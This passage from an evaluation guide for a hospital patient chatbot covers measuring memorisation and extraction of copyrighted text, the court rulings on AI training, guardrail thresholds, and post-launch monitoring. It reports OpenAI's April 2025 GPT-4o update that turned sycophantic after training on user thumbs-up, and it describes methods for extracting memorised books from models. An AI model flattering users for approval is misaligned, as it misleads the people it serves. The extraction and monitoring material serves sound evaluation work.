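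A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct that text by examining the model, and extraction means getting the model to output it. A model can memorise a chapter that it will almost never output in answer to a patient's question. It can also output a page it never memorised, because the search put that page in the prompt. In an extreme example, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, told a chat model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had never seen. It repeated both sets equally well, so its copying was not evidence of memorisation.

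### Counting copied text

Suppose the textbook contains this 25-word sentence: "Patients should remove contact lenses, jewellery and nail varnish before they leave the ward, because staff must be able to see and reach the skin." A search for exact copies would miss a reply that changed "should" to "must" and "varnish" to "polish". Two other measures would catch it:

| Reply | Longest shared run | Words shared in the same order |
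|---|---|---|
| The sentence with those two words changed | 16 words | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| "Take off jewellery, contact lenses and nail varnish on the ward so that your skin is visible." | 3 words | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The last column measures near-verbatim overlap, which small edits barely reduce. Evaluators also report the share of the whole work that a model reproduces. If the textbook has 200,000 words, sixty scattered 50-word passages make up 1.5% of it, as does one continuous 3,000-word extract. Evaluators need to report the longest run alongside the share, because a reader could use the extract in place of part of the book but probably couldn't use the scattered passages that way.

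None of these measures detects a story that takes its plot and characters from a novel but uses new sentences. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, tested for both kinds of copying. For literal copying, they gave models 200 words from one of 16 books and compared the continuation with the next 50 words. They counted a copy if the near-verbatim overlap was above 0.8 out of 1. For plots and characters, they used study guides to 118 works of fiction and had GPT-4 list about twenty main events from each. The models then had to write an original story from an opening based on one of those events. Software counted how many of the book's other events and characters turned up, with thresholds of five events and three characters. These are the percentages of replies that exceeded each threshold:

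| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so a word-matching test alone would have shown only the improvement. The event figures are rough, because when people checked a sample, about a third of the events the software reported were not in the story. The openings came from the books' own plots, so an ordinary request for a story would probably lead to less copying.

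### The chance of reproducing a passage

The usual test gives the model the first half (often 50 tokens) of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the exact second half. The test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token, so it produces one yes-or-no answer per passage. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, a single reply may miss a passage that the model reproduces only occasionally.

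*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the probability that the model will produce the exact continuation. The software runs the model once over the known text, records the probability of each correct token, and multiplies these probabilities together. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

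Call this probability *q*. One sample fails to reproduce the passage with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. So the chance that at least one sample reproduces it is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the chance *q* that a single sample copies the passage is 0.01, a test that takes one sample will miss the copying 99 times out of 100. With 100 samples, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 samples, close to the 300 that the 3/*q* rule for rare failures gives.

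Greedy decoding can miss a likely passage every time. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the model's most likely token was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the correct 37th token was the second most likely. Greedy decoding picked the wrong token and never returned to the original text. Ordinary sampling would have reproduced the passage in about one of every six attempts (16.2%).

Hayes and colleagues also tested 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of them, whereas 16.07% were extractable given enough samples. Greedy decoding can also overstate how much a user would extract in only a few tries. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, it extracted 1.3% of emails, but it took more than 17 samples per email before the same share each had at least a 50% chance of appearing.

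All these probabilities apply only when the user has typed the text that comes just before the passage, which patients seldom do. If 20 of a million messages include that text and *q* is 0.3, the hospital should expect about six copies from those messages. Measuring *q* requires the model's token probabilities, but the figure of 20 has to come from the hospital's own traffic. Other prompts might also lead the model to reproduce the passage.

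### Ruling out coincidence

A model can reproduce text it hasn't memorised if the words are predictable, as with the ending of "Wash your hands with soap and". To measure this effect, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones. Predictability could therefore explain roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single new passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data.

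The same comparison can set a threshold for *q*. Suppose an evaluator scores 99 unseen passages, and a suspect passage gets a higher probability than all of them. If the suspect passage were also new to the model and otherwise similar, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first 1% of the time. Calling a passage memorised when it ranks first therefore has a false-positive rate of 1%. Lower rates require more unseen passages. The method also depends on finding unseen passages that closely match the suspect one, which is hard for a dead author like Arthur Conan Doyle because no new stories are being written.

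### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied probabilistic extraction to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. Half were chosen at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

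The researchers moved through each book about 10 characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

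Most models had memorised little of most books. But at the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorised practically all of *1984*. This table shows coverage at stricter thresholds:

| Model | Book | *q* at least 1% | *q* at least 10% | *q* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
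| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The presence of a book in a model's training data doesn't show that the model has memorised it, and neither does the model's size. Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are similar in size and all trained on Books3, but at the 0.1% threshold Llama covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek covered 3.9% and Qwen 5.8%.

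Coincidence can't explain these results. When the same researchers tested Llama models on books published after their training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the threshold. The figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because a longer lead-in can reveal more copying. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of lead-in to nearly 80% with 800.

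Extracting short passages from a model doesn't show that it can reproduce a whole book. But in a separate experiment, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and got a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering large parts of a few books from commercial models, but far less of most.

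Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it could still have memorised nearly all of a few books. For example, if a model can reproduce 95% of five books in a collection of 1,000 equally long books, and 0.1% of each of the others, the average is (5 × 95% + 995 × 0.1%) / 1,000, or about 0.57%. A random sample of 100 books would include none of those five about 59% of the time. Popular works are the most likely exceptions because quotations and extra copies of them appear all over the internet, and models memorise repeated text more readily. An evaluator assessing a publisher's complaint about one textbook therefore needs to test that textbook, because an average across a large collection is almost no help.

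A model may have memorised text that is still practically impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a later book by the author of *The Da Vinci Code* to set a threshold for memorisation, and concluded that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of it was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. They calculate that a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts a second.

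However, a passage with a low probability under ordinary sampling can sometimes still be extracted. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, the follow-up study *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that a different way of choosing tokens can often produce a near-verbatim copy in a single attempt, even when the passage's *q* is around 0.1%.

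### What courts have decided

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its replies were reproductions. The legal exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model.

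According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the lyrics had appeared in response to simple prompts, and the court held OpenAI responsible, not its users. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, about attributing altered lyrics to the authors. The ruling may change, since the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

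The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026 and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court found infringement in the training, the model, its offer to the public and its output. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the work. It also heard some of the research on extraction.

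London's High Court had taken the opposite view in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), holding that an image generator did not contain copies of the photographs used to train it. According to The Freelance, part of Getty's case failed because the acts in question had taken place outside the UK. The rulings differ on the law, but they also concern different models and kinds of work. Song lyrics are short and appear many times online, so we can infer little about whether an image generator has memorised a photograph from evidence that a chatbot has memorised a lyric.

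American cases have mostly depended on fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. In June 2025, two district courts ruled for the developers on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each ruling depended on the evidence in that case. The judge in *Bartz*, for instance, considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books.

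A federal appeals court ruled the other way on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross Intelligence. Ross had used editorial material from Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns, to train a legal search tool, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens developers of chatbots. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

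The next major test of whether AI training is fair use may be the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, calls them the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question and maintains that training is fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concludes that US courts had not settled the question by 5 November 2026.

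### Why no amount of overlap settles infringement

A rule such as "more than 50 matching words is an infringement" would be easy to apply, but the same count can have very different legal consequences:

| What the model outputs | Matching words | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a poem from 1850 | 60 | Out of copyright |
| A publisher's standard copyright notice | 60 | Little or no original expression to protect |
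| A leaflet the hospital has licensed | 60 | Permitted, if the licence covers this use |
| Most of a recent song lyric | 60 | May well infringe |
| A new story with a recent novel's plot and characters | Almost none | May still infringe |

The last row reflects an old principle that copyright covers more than the literal text. In a 1930 judgment quoted by Chen and colleagues, an American court explained that a plagiarist could otherwise escape by making immaterial changes. Copyright generally doesn't protect facts and ideas, so the paraphrase about nail varnish is much safer than the edited copy, although both give the patient the same advice.

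Exceptions such as fair use also depend on things that no text comparison measures, such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on sales. The effort needed to obtain the text may matter as well. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the copy and weaker when a user runs thousands of prompts to get one. They chose their 0.1% threshold to avoid false evidence of memorisation, and they note that the law may need a different one. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases.)

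They also conclude that memorisation claims are badly suited to class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many authors, because each book must be tested separately. Yet even a few memorised books can cause serious legal trouble. Damages in the US can reach $150,000 per infringed work, and if a model counts as a copy, so does every download of it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server might therefore hold a copy of protected works even if the chatbot never outputs them. A hospital in Germany should get legal advice on this before it installs the model.

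### Filters, licences and unlearning

An output filter compares a draft with a collection of protected texts and blocks or rewrites any long match. A stricter version works while the model is writing and rejects any token that would complete a forbidden sequence of words. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 70B, along with an instruction not to copy and a version of the model that Meta had trained further to follow instructions:

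| Version of Llama 3 70B | Literal | Events | Characters | Recall of facts from the books (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Told not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| With the filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

The filter removed nearly all the literal copying but barely changed the copying of plots and characters. The instruction had little effect. Further training reduced all three kinds of copying, but the model also recalled fewer facts. In other models, such training sometimes increased the copying of events.

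A filter can block only text that matches its collection, and it doesn't change what the model has memorized. The hospital should test the filter on exact copies, lightly edited copies and legitimate quotations. Suppose a filter that blocks any 12-word match stops 98 of 100 exact copies and 40 of 100 edited ones, but also blocks 30 of 100 correct quotations from approved articles. Reporting only the 98% would hide that the filter is easy to evade and that it withholds useful answers.

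A licence can permit copying without reducing how much occurs. The hospital can check whether its licences cover the chatbot's copying by tracing the long matches in a sample of replies to their sources. Suppose 60 of 1,000 replies contain a run of at least 20 words from a published work. In 52, the text comes from articles that the hospital owns or has licensed for this use, and in 6 it is out of copyright. That leaves 2 replies for a lawyer to examine. The hospital should check the terms of each licence as well as the titles it covers, because permission to store an article for searching may not include permission to show long extracts to patients.

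Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Kenthapadi and colleagues expect unlearning to become important for copyright and privacy, and they list practical, scalable methods among the open problems. A test of unlearning has to show that the text's influence is gone and that the model's other abilities remain.

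Suppose unlearning reduces a passage's *q* from 30% to 0.05%. The passage no longer counts as extracted, because 0.05% is below the 0.1% threshold, but the chance of at least one copy in 10,000 attempts is still 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A better target is the probability the model gives to similar text it has never seen, which for 50 tokens of a new book is usually many orders of magnitude lower. The evaluator should also repeat the test with longer lead-ins, since those revealed much more of *Beloved*, and after further fine-tuning, which might make the model reproduce the text again. The model should still answer questions about unrelated subjects as well as it did before unlearning.

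### Quoting a source without reproducing it

Exact wording is safest for doses and warnings, but a filter that penalises every long match would push the chatbot to paraphrase. Rewarding only faithfulness, however, would encourage it to copy whole pages.

Chen and colleagues point out that copying a long passage with proper attribution may infringe copyright even though it isn't plagiarism, so naming the source doesn't remove the conflict. The hospital could allow exact quotation of doses and warnings, limit the length of other extracts from third-party works, and require the chatbot to mark every quotation and link to its source. Lawyers would have to set the limits, because these depend on the licences and each country's rules about quotation.

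The hospital needs to know where copied text came from to decide what to fix. It can run the same question repeatedly, with and without the retrieved passages in the prompt. If a 40-word match with the textbook appears in 9 of 10 replies with the passages and in none of 200 without them, the prompt is almost certainly the source, and the hospital can shorten the extracts it supplies or license the book. If the match also appears without the passages, the model has probably memorised it, and removing the textbook from the search index won't stop the copying.

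## Watching a system once people use it

After launch, patients will ask the chatbot questions that the hospital didn't think to include in its tests, and the articles and the model will change as well. The hospital therefore needs rules for what the chatbot may send, and it has to keep measuring.

### Four steps and four layers

Kenthapadi and colleagues divide this work into four steps. Identification means finding and ranking possible harms, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Measurement means finding out how often each harm occurs and how severe it is. Mitigation means reducing the harms, then measuring again to see whether that worked. Operationalisation means planning how to run the system, including who acts when something goes wrong.

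Suppose the hospital's testers notice that the chatbot sometimes invents a date for stopping blood thinners. The hospital writes 100 questions about when to stop them and finds invented dates in 12 of the answers. After it instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to the clinic, the number falls to 3. The operating plan could then require a nurse to read every answer that mentions a blood thinner, and name someone who can stop the chatbot from answering questions on the subject.

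The survey also lists four layers at which to mitigate a harm. For the invented dates, they might look like this:

| Layer | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Model | Choose a model that declines more often when the passages give no date |
| Safety system | Hold back any answer with a date that the passages don't contain |
| Application | Instruct the model to refer these questions to the clinic |
| Positioning | Tell patients at the start that the chatbot can't say when to stop a medicine |

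Several layers of checks help most when they miss different bad answers. Two checks that each miss 20% of bad answers will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

Developers continue to identify harms after launch, because some failures surprise everybody. Microsoft added a category called "Disparaging, Existential, and Argumentative" harms to its evaluations after a *New York Times* journalist reported how the Bing chatbot had behaved. Kenthapadi and colleagues distinguish these unexpected failures from deliberate attacks, and recommend a process for responding quickly as well as testing before launch.

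### Setting the guardrail's threshold

Companies already use grounding checks as guardrails, and the survey cites products from Google and Microsoft. Such a check can score how well the retrieved passages support each sentence of a draft, and the hospital has to choose the score below which it blocks an answer.

Suppose the chatbot writes 10,000 answers a day, of which 2%, or 200, are ungrounded. Each answer gets the score of its least supported sentence, from 0 to 1. The hospital holds back answers that score below a threshold, and a nurse spends three minutes on each. On a labelled sample, the hospital has measured the guardrail's sensitivity and specificity at two thresholds:

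| Per day | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Ungrounded answers caught | 120 | 180 |
| Ungrounded answers missed | 80 | 20 |
| Sound answers held back | 196 | 980 |
| Answers to review | 316 | 1,160 |
| Review time | 15.8 hours | 58 hours |

The higher threshold catches 60 more failures but takes 42.2 more hours of a nurse's time, or about 42 minutes for each extra failure. That time would be well spent on mistakes about blood thinners but not on mistakes about sparkling water.

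The hospital could use both thresholds, applying the higher one only to answers about risky medicines. Suppose 500 of the daily answers concern these medicines and 50 of those are ungrounded. With the higher threshold, the guardrail misses 5 of the 50 instead of 20. Total review time rises from 15.8 hours to 18.4, or about 10 minutes for each extra failure caught.

At the higher threshold, 84% of the answers that reach a nurse are sound, so the nurse may get used to approving them and stop reading closely. The hospital can check for this by adding known bad answers to the queue. It could also drop the review and send a refusal whenever the guardrail flags an answer, but then 980 patients a day would miss out on a sound answer.

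As with the withheld test questions, the hospital should check its chosen threshold on answers that it didn't use to choose it.

### What to log and which answers to read

To help staff explain a bad answer later, the log should contain the question, the retrieved passages and their article versions, the draft, the guardrail's score, the answer the patient received, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Much of this is sensitive. Kenthapadi and colleagues note that ready-made software can detect personal information but may need adapting, because what counts as personal depends on the application. For example, a rare condition and an operation date could together identify a patient even without a name.

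Only a random sample gives an unbiased failure rate. If staff read 300 random drafts a week and 6 are ungrounded, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. The hospital could investigate whenever a week's sample contains 12 or more failures. If the true rate stayed at 2%, this rule would cause about one false alarm a year. If the rate doubled, the first week's sample would trigger an investigation about half the time.

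The sample has to include drafts as well as delivered answers. At the lower threshold, 80 of the 9,684 answers that go straight to patients are ungrounded, or 0.8%. This is the rate that matters to patients, but a rise in it wouldn't show whether the model or the guardrail had got worse.

At the lower threshold, 38% of the answers that the guardrail held back are ungrounded, so staff can quickly collect enough examples to find a common cause. But that 38% is not the chatbot's failure rate, and the held-back answers don't include the failures that the guardrail missed.

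Reports from patients can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an answer that distresses people. They are a poor way to find false statements, since a patient who gets an invented date for stopping a medicine has no reason to complain. Some patients will also report correct advice because they dislike it. The number of reports may double only because the hospital made the report button larger.

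### When the questions or the articles change

The failure rate can rise because people ask different questions, even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose it fails on 10% of questions about weight-loss injections and on 2% of all others. If the share of questions about the injections grows from 4% to 12%, the overall rate rises from 2.3% to 3.0%. To separate this effect from a change in the chatbot, the hospital can calculate the new failure rate for each subject and combine the rates using the old mix of questions. Here that gives 2.3% again, so the hospital needs a better article on the injections and has no reason to look for a fault in the model.

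Kenthapadi and colleagues suggest measuring shifts in prompts and responses, and combining these measurements with user feedback to find the subjects a model handles badly. Some shifts are easy to spot. If the share of questions the chatbot declines jumps from 8% to 15% overnight, an update to the search index may have failed.

When the hospital replaces an article, it should also check that the old text is gone, for example by searching the passages for a distinctive sentence from the old version. If that sentence is still there, the chatbot may keep giving the old advice, and the guardrail will approve it because a passage supports it.

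### The same question every day

A supplier can change a model without changing its name. The hospital can detect some of these changes by asking the model the same questions every day and comparing the answers.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeatedly asked several leading chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. A chatbot was consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of the question.

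Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

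A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next even if the company hasn't updated the model. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 30% of the time at random, then on two consecutive days it will give one right answer and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If it is right every day for 35 days and then wrong every day for the next 35, the chatbot or its search results have almost certainly changed. Asking the question several times on the same day shows how much the answers vary without an update.

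Ten weeks of daily answers are plenty to detect a lasting change in how a chatbot answers one question, but twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots mislead the public.

### An update that passed its tests

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a release can go wrong even when most measurements look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company normally runs test sets on an update, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks for dangerous behaviour, and gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users on the old version.

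The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Results on the test sets were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions.

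The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured what users liked. A larger test would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing that it was a problem. The testers' doubts were better evidence in this case, but one case can't show how often such doubts are right. This account also comes from the company itself and includes no test scores that outsiders could check.

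OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination, block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes.

The hospital could easily adopt a similar rule. If a nurse who tries a new version thinks something is wrong, the hospital would delay the release until someone has written questions to test that concern. The hospital should also keep the previous version ready to run, and practise switching back to it before an emergency.

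### The same model from a different host

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and the hospital might choose one by price. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tests whether these services, or endpoints, perform as well as the original model. Artificial Analysis runs the developer's official weights for each model on its own machines as a reference. It then gives the reference and every endpoint the same three tests, covering software tool use, scientific reasoning, and recall from about 100,000 tokens of text.

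An endpoint's score on each test becomes a percentage of the reference score, and the index is the average of the three. Artificial Analysis counts an endpoint as below the reference only if its whole 95% interval lies under 100. These are the results from October and early November 2026:

| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
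| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |
| Total | 103 | 24 | |

If every endpoint matched its reference, chance alone would put only two or three of the 103 below it, so most of the 24 shortfalls are probably real. The other 79 may not all match their references, because the intervals are fairly wide. The intervals averaged ± 4.3 points in the 45 cases that Artificial Analysis could compare with its earlier version.

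When hosted models differed from the reference, the causes that Artificial Analysis found were mostly in the surrounding software. Some hosts cut off long answers, ended requests too early or mishandled the model's instructions to other programs. Some models also did less reasoning than the reference at the same settings. People most often suspect cheap hosts of compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely, but all three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints that used a compact four-bit format were in line with the reference.

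These faults can have large effects. One GLM-5.3 endpoint stopped every reply at 16,384 tokens, often before the model reached an answer. The endpoint scored 7.6% on the reasoning test, compared with 63.6% for the reference.

The average can also hide a fault. Two Muse Spark Open endpoints scored about 50% on the tool test, roughly 15% lower than the reference's 59.1%. They nearly matched the reference on the other two tests, so their index was still around 95. A hospital whose chatbot uses a tool to look up appointments would care more about the tool score than the index.

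None of the three tests measures grounding, so the hospital should run its own questions through the exact endpoint it plans to use, and run them again if it changes hosts or the host changes its software.

### Invented citations in court

Some failures get past every check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

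Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content that AI had made up, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November, the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

These cases show that invented citations reach courts even though lawyers are supposed to check them. They don't show how often AI tools invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 filings but 0.01% of 10 million. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing. Each decision counts once, whether it involves one invented case or ten.

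Coverage is also uneven. Charlotin told Robert that it is particularly strong for the United States, where court information is easier to get. A country with few entries may have more careful lawyers or just less accessible records.

Even the trend is uncertain, because cases can be added to the database late. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at only 712 in late December 2025, so more than 200 older cases must have been added since. Recent quarters may grow in the same way, which could erase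 some of the decline.

Better tools may also remove most invented sources while models still misreport real ones, as happened with web search in HalluHard. A misdescribed case is harder to notice than an invented one, so it is less likely to be counted. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify both that the authorities they cite exist and that they cite them accurately.

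A smaller British collection has the same limits. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers and their firms. These shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because they also depend on how many filings each group makes and how closely courts check them. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

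### Who answers for a false statement

The *Mata* lawyers were responsible for what they filed, but courts have also begun to consider whether the company that runs an AI system is liable for the system's false statements. Trade publications and a consultancy have reported on two such cases from 2026, neither of which had reached a final outcome at the time of the reports.

MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and that Google is challenging the ruling. The court was the Munich Regional Court, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the sources they cited did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources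 themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

In July, Google also failed to end a defamation suit by the American activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The decision lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

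Both disputes concern statements that could damage someone's reputation, and different rules may apply to harmful medical advice. But the Munich court's reasoning, if upheld, would weaken the position of a hospital that relied on a notice saying "This chatbot can make mistakes". The false links between the publishers and scams were also grounding failures that a guardrail is supposed to stop, since the system had the sources and could have checked its summary against them.
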